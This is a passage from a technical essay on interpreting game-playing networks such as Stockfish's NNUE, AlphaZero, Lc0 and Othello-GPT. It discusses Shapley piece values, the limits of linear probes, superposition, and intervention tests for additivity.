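If NNUE added up a fixed value for each piece, the 23 values would sum to its evaluation minus its evaluation of two bare kings. The large gap comes from counting interactions several times, as with the three stones. Removing a piece also switches the network to a different set of later layers, because the position has 25 pieces including the kings and the switch occurs at 24. This has little effect here, since using the second set of layers for the full position too would raise each value by only 0.06, widening the gap slightly.

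The printout also shows the two paths inside NNUE separately. In this position, the additive path favours Black by 0.57, while the nonlinear layers, which can produce interactions between pieces, favour White by 2.12. The nonlinear layers therefore outweigh the additive path here, though one position doesn't show how common this is. Stockfish's developers removed the piece values from the printout in April 2026, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260419-0510* (2026).

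Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, used the same definition to calculate more than 12 million piece values from grandmaster games. They used Stockfish 17 at search depth 20, so their values reflect the search as well as the network. Taking a typical pawn as 1, they obtained 3.29 for a knight, 3.54 for a bishop, 3.77 for a rook and only 5.14 for a queen. They suspect the queen's value is so low because Stockfish now ties its score to the chance of winning, and further losses change that chance less once a player is a knight behind.

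Tang and colleagues also trained small networks to predict these values. A network that received only a piece's type, colour and square had an average error of 0.78 pawns. Adding a summary of the whole board reduced the error to 0.65 pawns. The improvement shows that a piece's value depends on the other pieces, as it would if they interact. It probably understates the dependence, because the summary left out whose turn it was and the remaining error was large. They note that their definition ignores interactions, since removing one piece can change the values of the others.

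In *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, Spinnato (2025) calculated Shapley values for individual pieces instead. He converted the engine's score to a probability that White wins and used a board with only the two kings as the baseline, with a probability of 0.5. The values of the other pieces then add up to the difference between 0.5 and the probability for the full position. In one example, a white rook with open lines gets 0.56 in White's favour, and a trapped black rook gets 0.32 in Black's favour. In another, a white pawn helps Black because it blocks a checkmate. He also compared Stockfish with Lc0 on one position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Stockfish valued a white rook far more highly than the black queen, whereas Lc0 gave the two similar importance.

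Spinnato warns that a piece's Shapley value is not the change that would follow from removing it. His examples are individual positions rather than a systematic test, and the engine searched each one briefly. Each additional piece doubles the number of boards to evaluate, so he puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings.

### Unnatural boards and the choice of reference

Some of the boards used to calculate these numbers can't occur in a game. In the Stockfish example, the black pawn on h4 stands between Black's rook on h5 and White's king on h1. Without the pawn, White would be in check with Black to move, which the rules don't allow. The pawn's value of +1.17 therefore depends on NNUE's output for an impossible position. When Spinnato's engine rejected a board, he switched the side to move, and if the engine still rejected it, he counted the board as a draw, or 0.5, even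 if White was about to win.

Removing pieces causes fewer problems in Go, because the resulting arrangement is always legal. Every remaining group keeps or gains an adjacent empty point. The arrangement can still be very unusual, as the levelling off in KataGo shows. The network's output on an unusual board is still part of the function it computes, so it can support a claim about that function, but a claim about what KataGo has learned from real games needs realistic boards. A researcher could test how much the unusual arrangements affect the results by removing equal numbers of black and white stones, or by moving stones to other plausible points.

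The interactions also depend on which stones stay in place. Suppose that A, B and a fourth stone D have a joint effect only when all three are present. If D is part of the fixed background, the effect appears as an interaction between A and B alone. In chess, Stockfish's piece values start from the full board, and Spinnato's start from the bare kings. The two starting points can give different values, just as stone A adds 3 to the full board but nothing to an empty one.

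Changing the scale also changes the list of interactions, because advantages that add in log-odds interact when converted to probabilities. Zhou and colleagues used log-odds, which avoids this source of interactions, but still had to correct for the levelling off. Spinnato needed a bounded scale to handle forced checkmates, so his Shapley values include interactions caused by the flattening of the probability curve. Repeating an analysis with several scales and starting points would show which interactions are robust.

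### Interactions and internal steps

The Harsanyi formula uses only a network's outputs, so two networks that give the same score to every board have the same interactions, even if one calculates each joint effect separately and the other works differently. Ren and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task rather than to the network's architecture or the sparsity of its internal features. A short list of interactions for KataGo would support a claim about the form of its output, but would not show that the network has a variable for any set of stones, or that a linear probe could read one.

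*HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes a network designed so that its units represent Harsanyi interactions. The number of units therefore limits how many interactions the network can learn. KataGo's architecture has no such constraint.

Stockfish's threat inputs partly fit this view, because each represents an attack by one piece on another and so depends on at least two pieces. But the network combines these inputs with many others before clipping the totals, so the effect of a pair's interaction on the final score can still depend on the rest of the board. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026) reproduces a later change that removed the inputs for attacks on kings. The program passed two tests for a loss of playing strength after the change.

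## What linear probes miss in nonlinear and distributed encodings

If a linear probe for king safety fails in every layer of a value network, the network may still contain the term in a form that can't be recovered with a weighted sum of activations. A researcher who thinks that the network's features differ from the engine's terms would nevertheless see the failure as support. One who splits the value into interactions between pieces wouldn't be surprised by it, because that description doesn't need a king safety variable.

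### Two bishops and an exclusive or

In many chess endings each side has one bishop left. If one moves on light squares and the other on dark squares, neither can challenge the other, and the ending is often a draw even when one side is a pawn ahead. Suppose that a layer has two units. Unit a is 1 if White's bishop moves on light squares and 0 otherwise, and unit b does the same for Black's bishop. The bishops are on opposite colours when exactly one of the units is 1, a relationship known as an exclusive or (XOR):

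| a | b | Opposite colours | Best linear probe | Two-unit probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the four cases are equally common, the linear probe has an r² of 0. Raising a from 0 to 1 switches the concept on when b is 0 and off when b is 1, so no single weight on a suits both cases. Yet the two units determine the concept completely, and a probe with two ReLU units gets it right every time:

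prediction = ReLU(a + b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1)

### When the probe computes the concept

The two-unit probe would score just as well if the network never compared the bishops, because the layer stores two separate facts and the probe does the comparison. With enough units and training data, a probe could work out mobility from the raw input, before the network has computed anything. In the blog post *Actually Othello GPT Has a Linear Emergent World*, Neel Nanda describes the extreme case, where a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves from a network's activations and reconstruct the board from scratch.

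The amount of information in a layer therefore doesn't show whether the network has computed a concept. McGrath and colleagues use the analogy of an encrypted image, which contains the same information as the original but is much harder to understand.

*Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) summarizes the debate over how powerful a probe should be. A probe that is too powerful can learn a relationship that isn't in the network, while one that is too simple can miss a complex encoding that is there.

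### Squeezing a chess position into 32 numbers

To compare probes, Pálsson and Björnsson built an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. This let them check separately what information a layer held. The input had 768 numbers, one for each combination of square, piece type and colour, and the layers had 1,024, 64, 32, 64, 1,024 and 768 units. The second half of the network received only the 32 numbers from the middle layer, so any fact a probe can read from the reconstruction must also be in those numbers.

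After each round of training, they probed the 32-unit layer and the reconstruction for two simple facts: whether White had a queen, which depends on 64 of the inputs, and whether a white queen stood on its starting square, which is a single input. They used a linear probe, a decision-tree model, and a neural network with hidden layers of 100 and 10 units. A set of one million positions gave the more complex probes enough data to learn from.

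For both facts, the linear probe's accuracy on the 32-unit layer levelled off and then fell as training continued, while accuracy on the reconstruction was still rising or had already reached 100%. The autoencoder was still passing on the information about the queen, but the linear probe recovered less of it. The neural probe's accuracy followed the reconstruction's more closely.

The second half of the autoencoder recovers the queen from the same 32 numbers, so the network can decode what the linear probe misses. This weakens the usual objection to strong probes, which is that they may extract information the network can't use.

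Pálsson and Björnsson report a reconstruction accuracy of 0.9973, which they call almost perfect. If they counted each of the 768 inputs separately, this means about two errors per board, the same number that one misplaced piece would cause. Answering "empty" for every input would score about 96%, because a position has at most 32 pieces. Their conclusion about the queen doesn't depend on this figure, since they probed the reconstruction for the queen directly.

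They call the experiment somewhat contrived. An autoencoder also has to preserve the whole position, whereas a value network can discard whatever doesn't affect the evaluation. The result is most relevant to the later layers of Stockfish's NNUE, which have as few as 15 units. AlphaZero's blocks have 16,384 activations each, so they have much less need to compress. The study also retrained Stockfish's network with certain concepts withheld, but that experiment concerns how much the concepts matter for playing strength.

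### Black and white, or mine and theirs

The best-known dispute about a nonlinear encoding comes from Othello, where a move turns over any lines of opposing discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move, using 20 million games of random legal moves. The network had eight layers with 512 activations for each move. It received only the list of moves, without the board or the rules.

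After training, the network's top choice was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before. Li and colleagues also trained a version without the games that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network could not simply have memorized the games.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates they found in any layer:

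| Probe | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Neural network | 1.7% | 25.4% |

The neural probe did little better than the linear one on the untrained network, so the neural probe was probably not reconstructing the board by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represented the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network with different labels. Instead of black and white, they used "mine" for discs of the player to move and "yours" for the opponent's. They reported these accuracies for the best layer:

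| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Neural network | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Their baseline for an untrained network, about 35%, is less useful than the one from Li and colleagues, because always answering "empty" would be right about 53% of the time.

The first set of labels turns the task into an exclusive or. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opposing disc. Let s be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If +1 stands for black and −1 for white, then:

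colour = m · s

If a layer stores m, the relationship between m and colour reverses with every move, so the two directions cancel when a linear probe is trained on all the moves. The probe can still recognize empty squares, which explains most of its score. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5% of the time, close to the 75.0% in the table.

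According to his blog post, Nanda arrived at the new labels after noticing a neuron that responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered ones. He then trained separate probes to distinguish black discs from white, one for positions with Black to move and one for those with White to move. Both were nearly perfect, and their directions were almost exactly opposite. He suspected that the earlier neural probe had extracted whose turn it was and whose disc was on the square, and combined the two with an exclusive or.

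Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's activations. To turn over a disc, they added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations in each layer and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors after these edits, 2.72 without an edit, and 0.12 after the more complicated edits based on the nonlinear probe. The linear directions therefore had the expected effect on the network's output, which makes it unlikely that the new labels merely suited the probe.

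### Labels that make an encoding look nonlinear

The same mistake is easy to make in chess. AlphaZero's input shows the board from the side of the player to move. Suppose a layer stores this player's lead in mobility. If White leads by 10, the layer holds +10 with White to move and −10 with Black to move. If both sides are equally likely to be on the move for any given lead, a linear probe has an r² of 0 for White's lead and 1 for the moving player's lead. McGrath and colleagues describe mobility as the moving player's score compared with the opponent's, which matches the input. A researcher using an engine that always reports scores from White's side would have to convert them first.

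Other mismatches reduce a linear probe's accuracy much less. Stockfish squares its king danger number to get the middlegame penalty, and a network might store the unsquared number instead. If the danger is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal frequency, a linear probe on the unsquared number predicts the square with an r² of 0.92. A straight line approximates a curve that always rises much better than a relationship that keeps changing sign.

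Relabelling can also be too easy, because a researcher can make any encoding linear by redefining the concept as whatever the unit encodes. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron containing the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron could be a nonlinear encoding of distance or a linear encoding of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer.

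A new label therefore needs support beyond a better probe score. The Othello labels had that support because the rules for a legal move refer only to one's own discs and the opponent's, and because the edits had the predicted effect. For a chess term, a researcher could similarly predict how an edit should change the network's evaluation.

### Three concepts in two units

A linear probe can recover a concept that has no unit of its own. If one unit holds p + q and another holds p − q, the encoding is distributed, because each unit carries part of both concepts. Linear probes still recover both exactly, since half the units' sum is p and half their difference is q.

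Problems arise when a network stores more concepts than it has units, which it can do by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers call this superposition. As an example, let A, B and C be 1 if the position contains a fork, a pin or a passed pawn, and 0 otherwise. A layer with two units could represent them by directions 120 degrees apart:

- Fork: (1, 0)
- Pin: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Passed pawn: (−0.5, −0.87)

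The activations are the sum of the directions for whatever is present. The first unit points along the fork's direction, so its value is the natural reading for a fork:

reading = A − 0.5·B − 0.5·C

A fork alone gives 1, a pin alone gives −0.5, and the two together give 0.5. If all three are present, both units are 0, just as they are when the position contains none of them.

How much this distorts a probe depends on how often the concepts occur together. These are the r² values for the fork:

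| Positions | Linear probe | Best possible probe |
|---|---|---|
| None, fork, pin or passed pawn, equally common | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Each concept present half the time, independently | 0.67 | 0.75 |

In the first row, applying a ReLU to the reading turns −0.5 into 0 and recovers the fork perfectly. A network can therefore overlap concepts that rarely occur together and lose little, because its next layer can remove the interference. A linear probe can't remove it, and in the second row even the best probe makes errors because it can't distinguish all three concepts from none.

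If concepts are uncorrelated with one another, the r² values of their linear probes on a layer can't add up to more than the number of units in that layer, however the network encodes the concepts. In the second row, three values of 0.67 add up to the maximum of 2. If the 768 inputs of the autoencoder were uncorrelated, linear probes for them on the 32-unit layer would have an average r² of at most 32/768, or about 0.04. Real chess inputs are correlated, so linear probes can do better, but they can't recover everything that the decoder can.

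Superposition makes moderate probe scores hard to interpret. An r² of 0.67 for king safety could mean that the network stores a rough version of the term, or that it stores the exact term along a direction that overlaps with those of other features. AlphaZero has 16,384 activations per block, far more than the number of concepts McGrath and colleagues tested, but nobody knows how many features the network stores.

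### Concepts spread over many squares

McGrath and colleagues penalize their probes' weights by λ · Σ|w|, which can lower the score of a concept that the network encodes linearly. AlphaZero has 256 activations for each square, so it could easily store a term such as mobility as separate contributions from 64 squares.

Suppose that a concept has a variance of 1. In one layer, a single unit holds its value. In another, 64 units each hold an independent contribution from one square, and the concept is their sum. A weight of 1 on each relevant unit gives a perfect prediction in both layers, but the penalty is λ in the first and 64λ in the second. The probe therefore accepts some error to make its weights smaller. If v is the variance of each unit, the best weight and the resulting r² are:

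w = 1 − λ / (2v), or 0 if this is negative

r² = 1 − (1 − w)²

For concepts with a continuous range, McGrath and colleagues tried penalties from 0.003 to 0.01. At the two ends of that range the formula gives:

| λ | One unit | 64 units | 64 units, contributions half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

In the last case, no single square improves the prediction enough to offset the penalty on its weight, so the probe's weights are all zero. A single unit encoding the same smaller concept would still give an r² of almost 1.

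The calculation leaves out the noise from thousands of irrelevant activations, and testing λ on separate positions would usually have ruled out a penalty this harmful. But the calculation gives another possible reason why AlphaZero's r² falls from one block to the next, since a later block might spread a concept over more squares. A researcher could check this by adding up each of the 256 kinds of activation over the whole board before fitting the probe. A concept that is a sum over squares would then need only one weight.

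### Why the encoding needs some limit

One response to these problems is to allow any encoding and test it by intervention. Suppose a researcher thinks a network adds material to king safety. The researcher looks for a reversible map from the activations to new coordinates, some of which represent king safety. The researcher then runs the network on one position, replaces those coordinates with their values from a second position, and maps the result back to activations. If the hypothesis is right, the output should combine the first position's material with the second position's king safety.

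Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if the map can take any form. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network's layers can accommodate the order of the algorithm's steps.
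- The network solves the task that the algorithm describes.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task has a map that matches the network to it perfectly. Each input has its own activations, so an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table and assign each input whatever value the algorithm requires.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that such maps can also be learned. In one task, a language model has to complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, they matched this algorithm almost perfectly to language models with random weights, and less accurately to small trained models that couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained version of a larger model, and their success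 roughly followed the model's performance during training.

The powerful maps no longer worked well when the names in the test sentences differed from those in the training sentences. Testing on new kinds of input is one way to expose a map that has only memorized its examples. In another task, the nonlinear map that Sutter and colleagues used could not match one of the three algorithms they proposed. They see a link to the older debate about probes, in which researchers proposed several remedies, such as measuring how well a probe can memorize or weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but never settled on one.

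The theorem covers networks that choose among separate outputs, but a similar problem arises for value networks. Any evaluation equals the sum of Stockfish's terms plus a remainder. If the map is unrestricted, a researcher could probably match NNUE both to a program that computes those terms and the remainder separately and to one that multiplies some of them. The researcher would learn little about NNUE from either match. A claim that a network has a variable for king safety therefore has to include an assumption about how the network may encode it, most commonly that the encoding is linear.

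### Evidence for and against linear encodings

Among game networks, the best evidence for linear encodings still comes from Othello-GPT. Besides the board, Nanda and colleagues could decode which discs the latest move had flipped, scoring 97% on a measure that balances missed discs against false alarms. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear board probe succeeds even on a single-layer version. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses linear probes for the board and the flipped discs to check simple rules that describe individual neurons, but it does little to test the probes themselves.

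*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. It presents more direct evidence that models trained to predict Othello moves recover the layout of the board. A model could recover the layout without encoding the state of each square linearly, so linear encoding needs a separate test.

Othello-GPT also differs from a value network in the information its task requires. Any disc can affect which moves are legal, so tracking the whole board helps a network predict legal moves. Li and colleagues trained another version on about 112,000 games between human players trying to win. The board state was harder to decode from this version, with an error rate of at least 9.4% even for the neural probe. A commenter on Nanda's post argued that a network trained to win discards facts that don't affect the result. The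 smaller training set could also explain the difference. Nanda and colleagues tested their new labels only on the version trained on random games.

The evidence from other networks is mixed. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no one had yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable nonlinearly, but it describes small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose encodings are clearly nonlinear. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that some concepts have nonlinear encodings. Part of the disagreement is over whether to call a feature linear if it needs several dimensions at once.

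Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove every false match. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate a variable that the network doesn't have. In one language task, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. More flexible maps increase this risk, but simple rotations fail on tasks that need more flexibility. A chess researcher could make a similar error by combining features for attacks and pawn structure into a "king safety" variable that the network never uses as a unit.

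Theory also doesn't yet predict what representations chess networks will learn. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives equations for how linear representations develop during training. Its results for linear networks remain approximately correct for a smooth, S-shaped activation function under some conditions, but the results for ReLU differ greatly. AlphaZero uses ReLU and NNUE uses a clipped version of it, so the results for linear networks may not apply to either.

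## Whether a decodable term takes part in the evaluation

Even if a linear probe recovers king safety perfectly from a layer, the rest of the network may not use it. If the next layer gives the relevant activations a weight of zero, the probe still has an r² of 1, but the term has no effect on the evaluation. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation rather than causation, and that a probe may detect another quantity that tends to accompany the concept. In networks for Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board, researchers found that probes could decode some concepts the networks did not use.

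To find out whether a network uses a term, a researcher has to change the term and see whether the output changes. The same experiment can test additivity, because a network that adds up its terms should respond predictably to such changes.

### Two tests of additivity

Let h be the activations of one layer in some position, and let V(h) be the value that the later layers compute from them, before any final tanh. Let d1 be a change to the activations that raises the reading for one term by 1 and leaves the readings for all other terms alone, and let d2 do the same for a second term. If the network computes a weighted sum of the terms, the effect of d1 is the same constant c1 in every position:

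V(h + d1) − V(h) = c1

The effects of the two changes also add up exactly:

V(h + d1 + d2) − V(h + d1) − V(h + d2) + V(h) = 0

The first equation gives a constant-effect test, and the second gives a joint-effect test. The joint effect is calculated with the same subtraction as for White's two bishops, applied to activations instead of pieces.

As an example with invented numbers, let m be White's lead in mobility and k the danger to Black's king. Network A computes 0.5·m + 0.2·k. Network B computes 0.5·m + 0.2·k + 0.1·m·k, so mobility is worth more when the enemy king is in danger, as it was in Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation. Raising each term by 1 in network B has these effects:

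| Position | Value | Raise m | Raise k | Raise both | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0, k = 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.8 | 0.1 |
| m = 2, k = 1 | 1.4 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +1.1 | 0.1 |
| m = −1, k = 3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | +0.1 | +1.0 | 0.1 |

For network A, every row would show +0.5, +0.2, +0.7 and a joint effect of 0. Network B fails both tests, and network A would too if the researcher measured its output after a tanh.

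### What the tests can and can't detect

A network can fail the constant-effect test and still be additive. If its evaluation includes k², for example, raising k from 0 to 1 adds 1, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds 3. The test should therefore compare positions in which the term starts at the same value. In an additive network, a given change to the term will then have the same effect whatever the other terms are.

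The joint-effect test allows for such curves only if each change affects a single term. Suppose the value is m + k², where m is mobility and k is danger, and both start at 0. The mobility change raises m by 1 but also raises k by 0.5, and the danger change raises k by 1. The mobility change alone adds 1.25 to the value, the danger change alone adds 1, and both together add 3.25. The test therefore gives a joint effect of 1, even though the value is additive.

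The weights of a probe are usually not the right direction for changing its concept, because adding them to the activations can change other concepts too. For example, suppose a layer has two units with activations z1 and z2, the mobility probe outputs z1, and the danger probe outputs z1 + z2. Adding the danger probe's weights to the activations raises both units by 1, which also raises the mobility output. Raising only z2 changes danger alone. A researcher should therefore check the other probes after every change.

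The last step of AlphaZero's value head before the tanh is a weighted sum of activations. A given change to those activations always shifts the sum by the same amount, and the effects of any two changes add up, even if earlier layers combined the terms in a complicated way. The tests are therefore informative only in earlier layers.

Very small changes cause a similar problem in a ReLU network. If no ReLU switches on or off, the output changes linearly, so the effects of two small changes within one position add up exactly. To reveal an interaction, the changes have to be about as large as the differences between real positions.

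No published study appears to have run either test on engine terms in a value network. The closest evidence on whether a network uses a decodable concept comes from retraining Stockfish's network without certain concepts and from altering the activations of Lc0's network while it chooses a move.

### Training Stockfish's network without a concept

In the same study as the autoencoder experiment, Pálsson and Björnsson trained Stockfish 15.1's network on positions generated by Lc0. They then trained six more versions, each without any position that contained a particular concept. Four of the concepts were advantages that only one side has: a queen, a pair of bishops, a pair of rooks or a pair of knights. The fifth was opposite-coloured bishops, with exactly one bishop on each side. The sixth, exactly five pawns on dark squares, was a contrived concept that they expected to be irrelevant.

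They replaced the discarded positions with others, so each network trained on the same number of examples. No concept removed more than 14% of the dataset. Each of the six networks then played 9,000 games against the regular one, at search depths of 14, 15 and 16:

| Hidden concept | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Queen advantage | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Bishop pair advantage | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Rook pair advantage | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
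| Knight pair advantage | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Opposite-coloured bishops | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Probes on the regular network decoded the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, but hiding the bishop pair lowered the network's rating by about twice as many Elo points as hiding the knight pair. The 11.7-point difference is more than twice the combined margin of error. Two concepts can therefore be about equally decodable but differ in their importance for playing strength.

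Pálsson and Björnsson fitted piece values to each network's output to check that hiding a concept had changed the evaluation as intended. The network trained without queen advantages valued the queen at about half a pawn less. The one trained without the bishop pair undervalued the second bishop, and the one trained without the knight pair overvalued the second knight.

The errors for bishops and knights went in opposite directions. This would make sense if the regular network had learned interactions between pieces, with two bishops worth more than twice one bishop and two knights worth less than twice one knight. But the retrained networks may not have extrapolated by adding piece values, so this is only indirect evidence.

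The Elo losses also don't measure quite the same thing as an intervention on a trained network, because hiding a concept tests how much the network needs examples of it during training. If a network can learn the value of a rook pair from other positions, hiding rook pairs will reduce its Elo only slightly, even if the finished network relies heavily on the concept. A network can also lose strength because the hidden positions would have helped it learn other things. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that they may have removed correlated concepts along with the intended ones.

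### What six concepts can support

Pálsson and Björnsson then asked which probe results best predict importance, measured in Elo points. They calculated correlations for the accuracy on the regular network and for the amount by which accuracy fell when they hid the concept during training:

| Probe | Accuracy | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 |
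| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 |

They concluded that accuracy correlates only moderately with importance, and recommended the neural probe and the comparison with a retrained network. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network, a common control, did not help.

Six concepts are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.2 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.73, and about 0.4 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.92. The first interval is compatible with no relationship between accuracy and importance, and both are compatible with a very close one.

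A second calculation in the study supports the same conclusion. Pálsson and Björnsson predicted the Elo loss for each concept from a line fitted to the other five. Predictions from the linear probe's accuracy were off by 9.6 points on average, compared with 10.2 points for guessing the mean loss of the other five concepts. Predictions from the fall in the neural probe's accuracy were off by only 3.7 points. But the fall in accuracy and the Elo loss both compare the same two networks. If removing the positions damaged a network in some general way, both could rise without the concept being important.

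The contrast between bishop and knight pairs needs less data, because one counterexample is enough to show that equally decodable concepts can differ in importance. However, none of the six concepts is a full engine term. The experiment also never hides two concepts at once, so it can't show whether their effects add.

### Steering Lc0 away from safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues instead intervened on a network that was already trained. They had noticed that Lc0's network often fails chess puzzles that it would have solved if its calculation had stopped at an earlier layer, and they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network plays a quiet move in 68.3%. The late layers favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats and protect the player's own king, so Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe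 play was overriding the solution.

To test this, they worked out how to change the activations so that the network would care less about safety. For each of Stockfish 8's terms, they calculated the direction in which a small change to a layer's activations most increases the network's preference for moves that raise the term. They averaged this direction over all 64 squares of 10,000 positions from ordinary engine games, scaled it to length 1, and added a multiple of it to the activations at every square:

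new activations = h + α · (average length of h) · direction

A negative α weakens the preference. The best result came from applying α = −0.5 in the second-to-last layer to the preference for reducing the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that were not in the general set. Changes in 50 random directions performed much worse.

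These results are good evidence that something along this direction affects which move the network chooses, but weaker evidence that the network has a variable for threats. Sandmann and colleagues chose the direction for its effect on the output and never decoded the term from the activations, so the direction could combine many separate influences on the move.

Steering might instead work simply by favoring certain types of move. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a push toward such moves would solve many of them. Sandmann and colleagues found that terms more closely tied to particular types of move did steer somewhat better. But the opponent's threats, the player's own threats and the vulnerability of the opponent's king all steered better than this relationship predicted. The player's own king safety did only slightly better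 than predicted, so the evidence that it has a separate influence is weaker.

### The value head on the same puzzles

The steering experiment measured the output of the policy head, which chooses moves. Lc0's value head uses the same transformer, and in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles it gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network preferred. This might suggest that the value head doesn't share the policy head's preference for safety.

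However, the comparison uses the positions after the two moves. In the puzzle position itself, the value head gave the player an average winning chance of only 21.6%, compared with 75.6% after the correct move. The value head therefore also misses most of these wins until the network is given the position after the winning move.

Sandmann and colleagues explain this by a relationship between the two heads. Since the network learned from games that it played against itself, the value of a position should roughly equal the average value of the positions that its own moves lead to:

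V(position) = Σ (probability of the move) · V(position after the move)

Calculated this way, the average chance of winning a forgotten puzzle is 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. The correct move has an average probability of 16.9% and contributes 12.8 of the 23.0 percentage points.

If the value head follows this relationship closely, a preference for safety is unlikely to affect it equally in every position. If weakening the preference doubled the probability of the correct move and reduced all the others in proportion, the chance of winning would rise from 23% to about 34%, based on the averages above. In a quiet position where every move gives the same chance of winning, changing the move probabilities would make no difference.

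This calculation does not test additivity. Sandmann and colleagues verified the relationship only for averages over many puzzles, and the relationship doesn't show how the value head computes its estimate. A direct test would apply the same change to the activations in many positions and measure the value head's output each time.

### Why one term is hard to change on its own

Both additivity tests require changing one term without changing the others. This is often impossible on the board because engine terms depend on the same pieces. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its own king. If a white rook attacks a black queen with Black's king directly behind it, moving the queen aside removes the threat to capture it but puts the king in check. Removing the rook avoids the check but changes material and mobility.

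Othello is easier in this respect because turning over one disc leaves the other squares unchanged. This may be one reason edits to Othello-GPT's board representation worked so well.

Researchers can change the activations directly instead of constructing a suitable position. But as McGrath and colleagues point out, this tests whether the network uses the activations that supposedly encode the concept, and may produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. For example, the edited activations might indicate that nothing can capture the queen, while others still indicate that a rook is attacking it. No position would produce this combination, so the later layers' response might not reflect how they normally work.

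The push in Lc0 was large enough that the edited activations may not have resembled natural ones. With α = −0.5, it was half as long as a typical activation vector, and it was applied to every square. The network solved more puzzles than before, so its calculation still worked, but this doesn't show that the activations were similar to natural ones.

Researchers can limit these problems in several ways. They can test random directions, as in the steering experiment, to see whether any change of the same size would have the same effect. They can also use activation patching, which replaces some of the activations with those from a similar position. Sandmann and colleagues used it on the forgotten puzzles, replacing activations one square at a time with those from a board with a small alteration, such as one piece added or removed. Each inserted value comes from an actual board, but the mixture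 of activations from the two boards may still be unnatural.

A researcher can also try to erase a concept from the activations. Pálsson and Björnsson describe earlier work in which erasing concepts using probes failed to remove them completely and sometimes destroyed other useful features. In another study they cite, later layers of a language model could recover some of the erased information because the method had removed only its linear part.

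McGrath and colleagues thought the best available solution was a second model that generates inputs with chosen concept values. Such a model could produce many realistic positions that differ in king safety but have the same material and mobility. It couldn't produce combinations that the rules of chess exclude, as with the pinned queen, so the joint-effect test would have to leave those out.

Even when a change has the expected effect, it may work indirectly. Sandmann and colleagues found that making the network more aggressive in one of its earliest layers helped almost as much as the best late change. In the puzzles that the early change recovered, about three quarters of the gain for the correct move appeared only in the final layer. The early change mostly weakened the later override, rather than making the intermediate layers better at finding the solution.

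### The closest tests of constant and joint effects

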